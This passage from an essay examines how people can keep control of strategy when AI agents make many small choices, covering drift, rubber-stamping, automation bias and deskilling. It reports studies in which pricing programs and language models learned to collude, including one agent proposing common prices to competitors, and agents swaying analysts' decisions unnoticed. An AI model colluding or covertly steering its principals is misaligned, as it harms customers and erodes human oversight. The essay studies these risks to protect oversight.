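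The objection applies most to acts that look ordinary, such as the corporal's comment in the British doctrine. A government chatbot might answer a routine question about a disputed border on the day that talks with the neighbouring country open. A list could not cover that answer without covering nearly everything the chatbot wrote. The government could still arrange to find out about such an answer quickly. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without it. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected even when it had only partial information. Quick notice helps less when a strategy changes through many ordinary choices, because there may be no single incident to report.

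## Working out what many small choices add up to

In May 1959 a railway closed its passenger line to Ithaca, New York. The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in every season, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people often went by car, bus or plane when they could, and the line no longer earned enough to keep running. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the closure dismayed the people whose choices had caused it. They had decided how to travel one trip at a time, without ever choosing to live in a town without trains.

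Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, built a general argument on this case in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Each traveller assumed the train would still be there next time. The railway combined thousands of these choices into one large, nearly all-or-nothing decision. A hundred customers might each pick an option and still have voted against the result if asked about it directly. Kahn thought a consumer could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

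Kahn also proposed a test in which each person in the town would ask himself how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledge was more than he had actually spent on fares, the market had failed to reflect what the train was worth to him. Kahn tried this only on himself, and people may imagine pledging more than they would actually pay, so the Ithaca case illustrates the problem well but is rather weak evidence for it.

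The travellers would have had to act together to save the train, whereas the shop owner can change her software's instructions alone. But nobody ever asks her the large question, just as nobody asked them. In her case, it is whether regular customers should pay more than strangers. The software only makes small changes, such as adding a few pence to the price of a saucepan.

### Strategies that nobody decided on

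Henry Mintzberg and James Waters (1985), in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent*, suggested looking for an organisation's strategy in what it does as well as in what its leaders plan. A deliberate strategy is one the leaders intended and then carried out. An emergent strategy is a consistent pattern in the organisation's actions that nobody decided on beforehand. They thought pure examples of either were rare.

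Mintzberg later gave an example in *Crafting Strategy* (1987). The National Film Board of Canada, a government agency known for short documentaries, paid for a film that unexpectedly ran long. The board had to release it in cinemas and so learned how to market a full-length film. Other film-makers took up the idea, and eventually the board had a strategy of making feature films.

One of the mixed forms that Mintzberg and Waters describe, the umbrella strategy, is close to the proposal that people set strategy and machines carry it out. Leaders set broad limits and let others choose what to do within them. If someone goes outside the limits, leaders can stop them, wait to see what happens, or move the limits. Each response depends on noticing the breach, but a pattern that leaders would have rejected can form entirely within the limits. For example, the shop's software can charge loyal customers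 extra without breaking the rule against selling below cost.

### How Intel left the memory business

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips, and its most important early product was a type of memory chip called DRAM. Intel's engineers also developed the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on a single chip, but the company had not planned for microprocessors to replace memory as its main business.

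A rule about factory space did much to bring that about. According to Shepherd's teaching case, *Strategy development at Intel*, the company's first financial director had devised the rule to keep Intel at the leading edge of technology. It gave each type of product factory capacity in proportion to its profit margin. As DRAM margins fell and microprocessor margins rose, capacity moved from DRAMs to microprocessors. The DRAM managers asked for reserved capacity and proposed allocating space by manufacturing cost instead, but senior management refused. Their decision to keep an accounting rule also left them less and less room to save the business on which they had built the company.

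Over ten years Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from 83 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and DRAM fell from 90 per cent of its revenue to 5 per cent. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, puts the market share slightly higher, at 2 to 3 per cent by 1984. Even with so small a share, top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996). They had once been right. Andy Grove, who ran the company with Moore, recalled in a passage that Commoncog reproduces that ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories". Some of the first hints that Intel should leave the memory business came from managers returning from Japan, who said they had felt mocked there.

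*Fading Memories* (1994), by the Stanford professor Robert Burgelman, reconstructs how Intel left the DRAM business. According to Lécuyer's summary in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019), Burgelman argued that middle managers had in effect chosen to leave in 1983 and 1984 by giving factory capacity to microprocessors, and that Moore and Grove endorsed the choice later. At the end of 1984 top management still faced the question of whether to leave, which Burgelman made into a classroom exercise in *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005). In 1985 top management accepted that Intel had to withdraw. The company lost $173 million in 1986 and cut nearly a third of its workforce.

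The rule was only part of the cause. Rumelt attributes the fall in market share mainly to Japanese competitors, whose more automated factories made fewer defective chips at lower cost. Lécuyer also traces the crisis to manufacturing. He reports that in the 1970s, usually only 10 to 20 per cent of the chips from Intel's production lines were good, and its equipment ran about a fifth of the time. If the board had reserved factory space for DRAM, Intel might simply have lost more money. As Intel became less competitive, the rule moved it into a different business month by month, without anyone having to propose the change.

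### Why some people admire the Intel case

Burgelman saw this as strategy working well. In *Strategy Is Destiny*, he argues that a large company can survive by letting its own projects compete for resources, so that it drops a failing business before the market destroys the whole firm. *Progress model of strategic business exit* (Burgelman, 1996) describes the exit as managers at several levels redirecting resources and skills toward more promising work. On this view, top management was right to ratify the change late, because leaders can't know in advance which new business will succeed and should rewrite the official strategy only once they are reasonably certain that one is viable. Intel was the largest semiconductor manufacturer in the world by 1992, which helps his case.

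This is a serious argument against treating every emergent strategy as a loss of control. The rule shifted capacity regardless of the leaders' attachment to memory. A principal who insisted on approving each shift might have protected a dying product out of loyalty.

But Intel's success was partly luck, because margins happened to be a good guide to where the computer industry was going. If the less profitable product had been the one with a future, following margins would have hurt the company, and there would probably be fewer case studies of a firm that failed this way. Despite the good outcome, Intel's leaders failed the third condition for keeping control of strategy, because they were slow to recognise that the company's decisions had departed from the strategy they believed in.

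Intel's managers also differ from an AI agent. Burgelman points out that a strategy that seems to emerge at the top of a company often began as a deliberate act lower down. Someone at Intel believed in microprocessors and could have explained why. When a pricing program's small choices add up to a policy, the owner may have no one to ask about it, because it may be that nobody at any level intended it.

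### How small choices become a large one

Small choices can gradually eliminate the alternatives to their combined result. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment, describing how almost half of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as people converted hundreds of small tracts. Each conversion left less marsh to protect, and the public never had a chance to say whether it wanted to lose half.

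Small choices also create commitments. Suppose the shop's software discounts cheap saucepans until they make up most of the sales. The owner gives them more shelves, signs a year's contract with the supplier and stops ordering the better ones. She could still reverse any single discount in a minute, but reversing the pattern would now mean breaking a contract. Burgelman calls an action tactical if its outcome does not significantly limit or expand later freedom to act. By this definition, one month's allocation of factory space at Intel would probably have counted as tactical, but ten years of allocations would not. The definition therefore has to be applied to the whole series of decisions as well as to each one.

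Other people then adjust to the pattern. When demand for chips surged in 1980, Intel could not fill its DRAM orders and had to send customers to Japanese suppliers. Customers who have settled in with a new supplier have less reason to return, so it makes more sense for Intel to give DRAM even less capacity. In the shop, regulars who discover that loyalty costs them money may start comparing prices elsewhere.

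The agent's choices also affect what the principal can learn. If the software never offers regulars a discount, the sales records can't show how they would respond to one. Regulars who leave in annoyance drop out of the figures for regular customers, so those who remain look content. When the owner reconsiders her strategy after a year, she may find that all her data support what the software was already doing, and though she could still choose differently, she would have to go against the only evidence she has.

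### One rule, run weekly and hourly

At Intel this process took about ten years, which gave people time to object, even if the objections failed. Suppose that a similar rule takes 0.5 per cent of a product's remaining capacity each time it runs and gives it to something more profitable. If the product starts with half of all capacity, its share after n runs is:

share = 50% × 0.995^n

A committee that applies the rule weekly will do so 13 times in a quarter and leave the product with about 47 per cent. Software that applies it hourly will do so 2,160 times in 90 days and leave about 0.001 per cent. A quarterly report that described only the rule would be the same in both cases.

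The product loses half its share about every 138 runs. That takes more than two and a half years at one run a week and less than six days at one run an hour. Even a manager who checked the hourly version weekly would find at her first review that the share had fallen from 50 per cent to about 22.

An obvious remedy is to shrink the step when the cycle gets shorter. If the software moved only about 0.003 per cent an hour, it would drift no faster than the committee. Speed is a danger mainly when someone automates an existing rule and keeps the old step size, perhaps because 0.5 per cent has always seemed cautious. Physical limits can also help, because nobody can refit a chip factory every hour, but a company can reassign advertising money or computing time almost as fast as software can decide to. The same arithmetic would apply if software adjusted, in small steps, the threshold at which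 a moderation system removes a post or the number of targets a military system proposes.

### A penny's bias in a million prices

Drift of this kind follows a rule that someone could read. A pattern can also come from a slight bias in how an agent judges each case. Let b be the bias that every choice shares and s the typical size of its random error. Over N choices the biases add up, while independent random errors partly cancel:

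total bias = N × b

typical total random error = s × √N

The total bias exceeds the total random error when the number of choices, N, is greater than (s/b)², where b is the bias in each choice and s is the random error in each choice. If b is one hundredth of s, this happens after 10,000 choices.

Suppose the software's prices usually differ from what the owner would have charged by about £1 in either direction, and are a penny too high on average. Nobody could detect that average overcharge by looking at a single price.

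| Prices set | Total from the bias | Typical total from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1 | £10 |
| 10,000 | £100 | £100 |
| 1,000,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |

The clerk, who sets 40 prices a day, would need 250 working days to set 10,000, while the software sets that many in 50 minutes. An owner could reasonably ignore a bias this small in the clerk's prices, because a year of ordinary mistakes would hide it and do as much damage. If the software has the same bias, it becomes the main error in her pricing within a morning.

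The bias also becomes easier to detect as the number of prices grows, and by about 40,000 prices it would be twice the typical random error. To detect it, though, she needs a sample of prices that she has set herself.

### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

The shop is an invented example, but economists have tested what happens when pricing programs compete. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two of them in a simulated market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous round. It learned by trial and error, updating its estimate of the long-run profit from each price. At first it often chose prices at random, but over time it more often chose the one with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions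 to cooperate.

The researchers used a profit scale on which 0 meant normal competition and 100 per cent meant a single monopolist. Over a wide range of settings, the programs ended up between about 70 and 90 per cent. The average was 85 per cent in the representative case, and it fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

High prices alone could have meant only that the programs were bad at competing, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over several rounds both returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how a cartel holds together. Two shopkeepers who had each told their software to maximise profit would have ended up with a policy of not competing, and neither could have identified the pricing decision that began it.

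The main objection is that the programs take too long to learn. In the representative case they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one round every ten minutes, as in the shop, that would take 16 years, during which costs, customers and competitors would all have changed. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have learned to cooperate with a simulated rival rather than the real one. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) doubted for similar reasons that such programs would learn to collude in real markets.

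Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that the prices set by pricing software depend on how the program learns. If it updates its estimate only for the price it charged, prices can end up far above the competitive level. If it also works out what the other prices would have earned in that round, prices fall close to the competitive level. This weakens any claim that pricing software must collude. It also means an engineer who picks a learning method for technical reasons may be choosing between competition and something like a cartel, a choice most owners would want to make themselves.

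Language models largely remove the objection about time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, set prices in a similar market. In each round the model received its instructions, a record of recent prices and profits, and its own notes about its plans. Each run lasted 300 rounds, which would take about two days in the shop. The models reached prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude.

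The researchers also compared two versions of the instructions. Both told the model to put long-run profit first, but one added a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but clearly higher without the reminder. Few owners would think of that sentence as a strategic decision, and a colleague tidying up the prompt might well delete it as too obvious. The researchers also examined the models' notes and found that concern about starting a price war helped explain the high prices.

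These were simple markets. Demand was stable, there were few sellers, and the same model ran both sides, which may make it easier for each to anticipate the other. A real shop faces new competitors and customers who can choose not to buy. The clearest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it, as one would expect if the software had weakened competition. But the researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices.

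In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated vending machine businesses, reported on how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaved in a simulation where several agents competed and could write to each other. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It proposed common prices to its three competitors and got them to agree. An owner who read the messages would have caught this at once, but she would have much more trouble catching the programs in the earlier experiments, because they left no messages.

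### When small choices stay small

Most collections of small choices never amount to a strategy. If errors are independent and favor no direction, they mostly cancel, and a million of them may matter less in proportion than a hundred. Five hundred clerks with different habits come fairly close to this, but copies of one model make correlated errors, and even a slight correlation prevents full cancelling. If any two errors have a correlation of only one in ten thousand, their shared part is typically a hundredth of the size of a single error, and it adds up over many choices just as the penny did. The owner would not know in advance whether it would push her prices up or down.

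Frequent review also keeps choices small, provided that the reviewer schedules it by the number of decisions or the total change rather than by weeks. The principal could ask for an alarm whenever a product's share of capacity has moved by five percentage points since she last approved it. Under the rule described earlier, the alarm would go off at the 22nd run, whether that took 22 weeks or 22 hours. She needs to know which totals to watch, and would be wise to include some that the agent is not trying to raise.

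Easy reversal helps most, because the shop owner can then correct mistakes she discovers late. But the combined effect of her choices has to be reversible, not just each choice. Every traveller from Ithaca could have gone back to the train on any day before May 1959, but that option did not help bring the line back afterwards. The shop owner can restore her old prices in a minute, but regulars who have found another shop may take years to return, if they return at all.

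An alarm or a reversible decision is of little use to someone who sees the figures and draws no conclusion. Intel's managers, for example, could see their share of the DRAM market falling for years. Kahn's test suggests that such figures would be harder to ignore if someone added up the small choices and presented the result to the principal as if it were a new proposal. If someone asked the shop owner whether she wanted to charge her regular customers three per cent more than everyone else, she could answer immediately.

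## Choosing among options the machine has prepared

The cheapest way to prepare proposals for the shop owner is to have the software write them. Suppose it sends her three pricing plans every Monday and recommends the second. No price changes until she picks a plan, and she can reject all three. But if she has picked the recommended plan forty weeks in a row and couldn't say what was wrong with the others, it is doubtful that she is setting her prices.

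*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone choosing among options a machine has prepared may think she has both. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions send up. Each level could overrule the one below but usually doesn't, because the people below know more and want roughly similar things, so approving their proposal seems safer than replacing it with a guess.

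### A model of rubber-stamping

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent look into several possible projects that seem alike at first. At least one is so bad for the principal that she would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

1. With probability E, the principal learns what every project would bring her. She picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends.
2. With probability 1 − E, she learns nothing and has to rely on the agent.
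3. With probability e, the agent learns what the projects would bring and recommends its own favourite. A principal who has learned nothing approves it, because on average it is better for her than no project.
4. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing.

The chance that she approves the agent's favourite without knowing whether she would have chosen it is therefore:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the software is well informed, with e at 0.9. If the owner examines her options properly 60 per cent of the time, E is 0.6 and the result is 0.36. If plans arrive so fast that she can examine only one in twenty, E falls to 0.05 and the result rises to 0.855, though her formal authority is unchanged. The software's preferred plan goes through somewhat more often than these figures, because the owner will sometimes prefer it too after examining the options.

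Overload and urgency both lower E, and fast machines create a lot of both. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and by then usually have to approve it. Making the machine wait also loses time. Pistillo and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input.

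### When the principal gains by letting go

In the model, the principal may still be better off after losing control if her interests are close to the agent's. An agent who expects her to overrule him has little reason to investigate, so when she interferes less, he takes more initiative and finds better projects.

Let α be the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. Before counting the cost of her time, her expected profit as a share of the best possible is:

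E + (1 − E) × e × α

The table uses invented values to compare a principal who is usually informed with one who rarely is.

| Agent | Interests | E = 0.6 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works harder when left alone (e rises from 0.5 to 0.9) | Close (α = 0.9) | 78% | 82% |
| Works harder when left alone (e rises from 0.5 to 0.9) | Distant (α = 0.5) | 70% | 48% |
| Works equally hard either way (e = 0.9) | Close (α = 0.9) | 92% | 82% |
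| Works equally hard either way (e = 0.9) | Distant (α = 0.5) | 78% | 48% |

An ambitious division manager may well work harder when left alone. Pricing software probably doesn't, because it isn't discouraged when the owner rejects its plans, and how thoroughly it investigates depends on its design and on how much computing time she buys. So the best argument for giving a human subordinate real authority is much weaker for a machine. The remaining reason to give it authority is the time the owner saves, which could easily be worth ten points of profit to someone with 2,000 products to price.

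It is less likely to be worth thirty, so she needs to know how closely the software's aims match her own. An owner who never examines the options has no good way to find out.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

The principal in the model knows when she is uninformed, but people who work with AI agents may not know when they are. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the important decisions.

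In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative, and had to recommend whether to expand or end the cooperative's advisory programme for farmers.

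Each analyst made four decisions, each with two defensible answers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the pairs. Analysts could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could assess all the members or a narrower group. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels or by difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. The fourth decision was how to weight the data.

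The first of these is partly a choice of goal, though they look like technical matters. Harvest per hectare suits a cooperative that wants to grow more food, but one that wants its farmers to keep more of their money would do better to use harvest per unit of cost.

A coin flip set which option the agent would favour in each of the four decisions and in the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option but was instructed to change its position if the evidence contradicted it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press account. None of the fifty analysts had a neutral agent, so the comparison is between analysts whose agents favoured different options. If the agents had made no difference, about half the choices would have matched the option the agent favoured.

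In fact 86 per cent matched. The figure ranged from 81 per cent for which farms to assess to 92 per cent for how to measure the harvest, as Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reported. Some of those matches would have happened anyway. If a share x of the choices simply followed the agent and the rest split evenly, then:

x + (1 − x) / 2 = 0.86

This gives x = 0.72, so on that assumption the coin settled nearly three-quarters of the analytical decisions.

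The agent's leaning had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured the other side, and chance could explain this gap. According to Mediafax, the researchers' explanation is that by then the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with. However, the agent's four earlier leanings alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer.

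That last analysis was exploratory and deserves less weight than the 86 per cent. If it holds up, it is a problem for a principal who leaves the details to the machine and keeps the final decision for herself, because even if she judges the final figure independently, the agent may already have largely determined it.

### Whose recommendation it was

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent of those who answered the question rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed those who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who credited the agent. A principal's own account therefore seems a poor way to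 tell whether she is still in charge.

These results don't show that the analysts chose badly, since both options were defensible every time and someone with no strong preference can sensibly take a suggestion. The trial also can't separate analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who just went along. It covered one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes, and the researchers had made the agents' leanings stronger than usual to measure their effect. The farms were imaginary, so the choices had no real consequences. A director of a real cooperative might have argued more, but she would probably have known less about statistics than these analysts did.

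The agents may even have helped. Another 11 analysts chose to work without one, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the fifty who used one. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But Mediafax adds that they had less experience on average, so the difference can't simply be credited to the agents.

The trial's conditions were in one respect more favourable than ordinary use, because a coin flip varied the agents' leanings. Copies of one model usually lean the same way, so thousands of separate organisations could measure success the same way without having discussed it.

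### Deference where there is a right answer

In other studies, people have followed machines into obvious mistakes. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency, and a test at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. Psychologists call this automation bias. According to the same column, the person who was supposed to prevent the accident may become what the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system he could barely influence, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

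Expertise does not reliably protect people from being swayed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices, and the agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it, much like the analysts who forgot to mention Claude.

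A run of bad results should make an owner more careful about delegating to a machine, but perhaps not careful enough. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were more likely to delegate decisions to an AI system when they believed more strongly that it would be right. New evidence changed that belief in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory required. If an owner thinks her software is right 90 per cent of the time, and the evidence should lower her estimate to 70, this pattern suggests she would lower it only to about 80. Updating this slowly would also keep her from abandoning good software after one unlucky week.

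Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions, which is the division described in the proposal. But a count of who made each decision may not capture any influence Claude had on the people deciding. The fifty analysts also formally made their own decisions, and they did not notice the influence on them.

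Users' satisfaction is not much help either. In a separate study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that, at the time, people tended to like exchanges that could undermine their judgement, but tended to rate them poorly once they appeared to have acted on the result. Those conversations mostly concerned personal and emotional decisions, so the finding may not apply well to a board approving a budget.

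### Forming a view first

An obvious precaution is for the principal to make up her mind before the agent gives its opinion. The trial has some evidence on this, because some analysts had already taken a side when the agent argued its case. They switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed.

Since a coin flip determined whether the agent agreed with them, analysts with a prior view would have sided with the agent in roughly three-quarters of cases, compared with 86 per cent overall. A prior view may therefore help a little, but this is uncertain because nobody assigned the analysts to form one, and those who spoke first may already have been surer of themselves.

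It might work better if the principal wrote down her choice and her reasons. She could still change her mind, and sometimes should, but she could see that she had and check whether she accepted the new reasons or had just read them most recently. This takes time, though. Forming a view raises E, and the owner handed over her pricing because she could not keep E high for everything. She could do it for the few choices that express what she wants the shop to be, which would also give her some practice in judging them.

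### Asking for a rival proposal

The principal could also have a second agent argue for a different plan. People seem willing to hear such arguments. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma. Forty per cent chose one that agreed with their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, 31 per cent chose one that agreed with both their reasons and their decision, and 29 per cent chose one that reached their decision for other reasons. The result only concerns which adviser people would consult, and they may not decide any better afterwards.

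*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) also provides a theoretical case for a rival. It models a principal who picks an expert to investigate on her behalf. If she is already nearly certain which option is best, an expert who shares her beliefs will take that option without looking further. An expert chosen for having different beliefs might investigate the alternatives. In the model, picking the expert this way never narrows the range of options considered and sometimes widens it.

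No trial seems to have tested yet whether rival proposals reduce deference in judgement calls like the cooperative's. Two copies of one model might also produce fluent arguments for opposite sides while omitting the same third option. Whoever drafts the options has power over the choice. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, the agent decides which of its findings to pass on. If the shop's software offers surcharges of two, three or four per cent for regulars, the owner can choose freely among them without ever seeing the plan she would have wanted, which is no surcharge.

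She keeps some leverage even when badly informed. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one project would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. She needs evidence she can verify for this. Such evidence could show that a plan sells nothing below cost, but no evidence can establish that harvest per hectare is the right thing to measure.

For choices of that kind, the machine's speed can help the principal. Four decisions with two options each give sixteen possible analyses. A human analyst probably wouldn't run them all, but an AI agent could, and report how many favour expanding the programme. If fifteen do, the agent's leanings matter little, but if only eight do, the cooperative's directors can see which decisions change the answer and discuss whether they want larger harvests or lower costs before they approve anything. They would still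 need someone other than the agent to check whether it had left a fifth decision off the list.

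## Keeping the understanding needed to set goals

To notice that an agent left a decision off its list, a person has to know the work fairly well. The cooperative's directors may know it now, because some of them have farmed or have hired people who did such analyses by hand. It is harder to say where they would get that knowledge after ten years of only setting goals while machines did the rest.

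An early form of this problem appeared in industry. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at plants and aircraft in which engineers had automated what they could and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An operator can devise a new strategy for an unusual situation only if he knows how the process behaves.
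2. He gains that knowledge by acting on the process and seeing the result, and he forgets it if he doesn't use it.
3. Automation leaves him little to act on.
4. He is therefore badly prepared when something unusual happens, which is when he has to take over.

Classroom teaching does not preserve the understanding needed to set goals, because people remember little of what they never practise. Watching a computer work is not enough either, because when it weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge thought this was impossible if the company had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

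Her operators had to take over the controls, but a principal who sets strategy may never touch them. The first step of the argument still applies to the principal, because the proposal leaves people to choose the strategy in unfamiliar situations. It is unclear whether the principal needs the operator's detailed knowledge or whether a more general understanding would be enough.

### Skill, awareness and a sense of what is feasible

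A supervisor can lose three kinds of understanding, at different speeds. The first, skill in the task, fades over months or years. Bainbridge reports that an experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An experienced operator who only watches the process for long enough may become a novice again. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

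Awareness of the current situation can disappear within a shift. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. The shop's software makes 6,000 pricing decisions in half an hour, so its owner could never catch up on individual prices. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect commanders to cope with this kind of overload by bundling many machine recommendations into one higher-level approval, and so to know less about what they are approving.

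Developers reported something similar in the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They rated their control over the design of their code 1.17 points lower when they worked with AI, and said they more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. Their ratings for writing original code and fixing bugs hardly changed. These are only impressions, but they suggest that people can lose awareness of a task while still feeling able to do it.

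The shop owner also needs a sense of what is feasible. Years of pricing by hand may have taught her that customers will accept higher prices for saucepans but not for glasses, which helps her decide what margin to ask for. This sense can become unreliable even if she forgets nothing, because the machine changes what is possible. A principal with outdated knowledge may ask for too little as easily as too much.

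Some developers find out what is feasible by working on the goal with the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this co-planning, which includes drafting a plan together or giving the agent part of a solution to start from. But writing part of a solution takes some skill, so developers who lose that skill may eventually find it harder to judge what is feasible.

Henry Mintzberg objected more generally to separating planning from doing. In *Crafting Strategy* he compared a manager to a potter, who works out what to make partly by handling the clay. If one person thinks and another acts, the thinker may never hear what the other has learned. In his example, the National Film Board of Canada had little reason to consider how to market a full-length film until it had one to release. When an AI agent does the work, nobody may retain what was learned, since the agent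 may not remember the work once its session ends.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The clearest evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

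The doctors and patients weren't randomly assigned, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. But the result suggests that a little manual work may not be enough to preserve skill, since these doctors found less in the later period even though each did about 34 unassisted colonoscopies.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after, differences that chance could explain. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent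 with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but it was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each procedure.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some of their patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover when the help is withdrawn. The results may also disagree less than they seem to, because the margin of error for the experienced Norwegians includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

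Using the software from the start of training may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with it later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six. In all of this work, the software pointed things out to a doctor who was still holding the instrument, whereas a principal who only sets goals is much further from the task.

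### Programmers who learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a skill in the first place. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full answer. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI was not significantly faster, and it did worse on the quiz. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, but Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest in debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

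How programmers used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four who let it do everything finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so the higher averages may reflect more curious programmers rather than how they used the assistant.

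Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied a situation closer to that of a person directing an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended the game using only the chatbot for help.

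Students who used the agent built a better first version in less time but understood it much less well. Their average score on the questions was more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot group's. If scores followed a normal distribution, at least 79 per cent of the chatbot group would have scored above the agent group's average. The agent group did slightly better at extending the game, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

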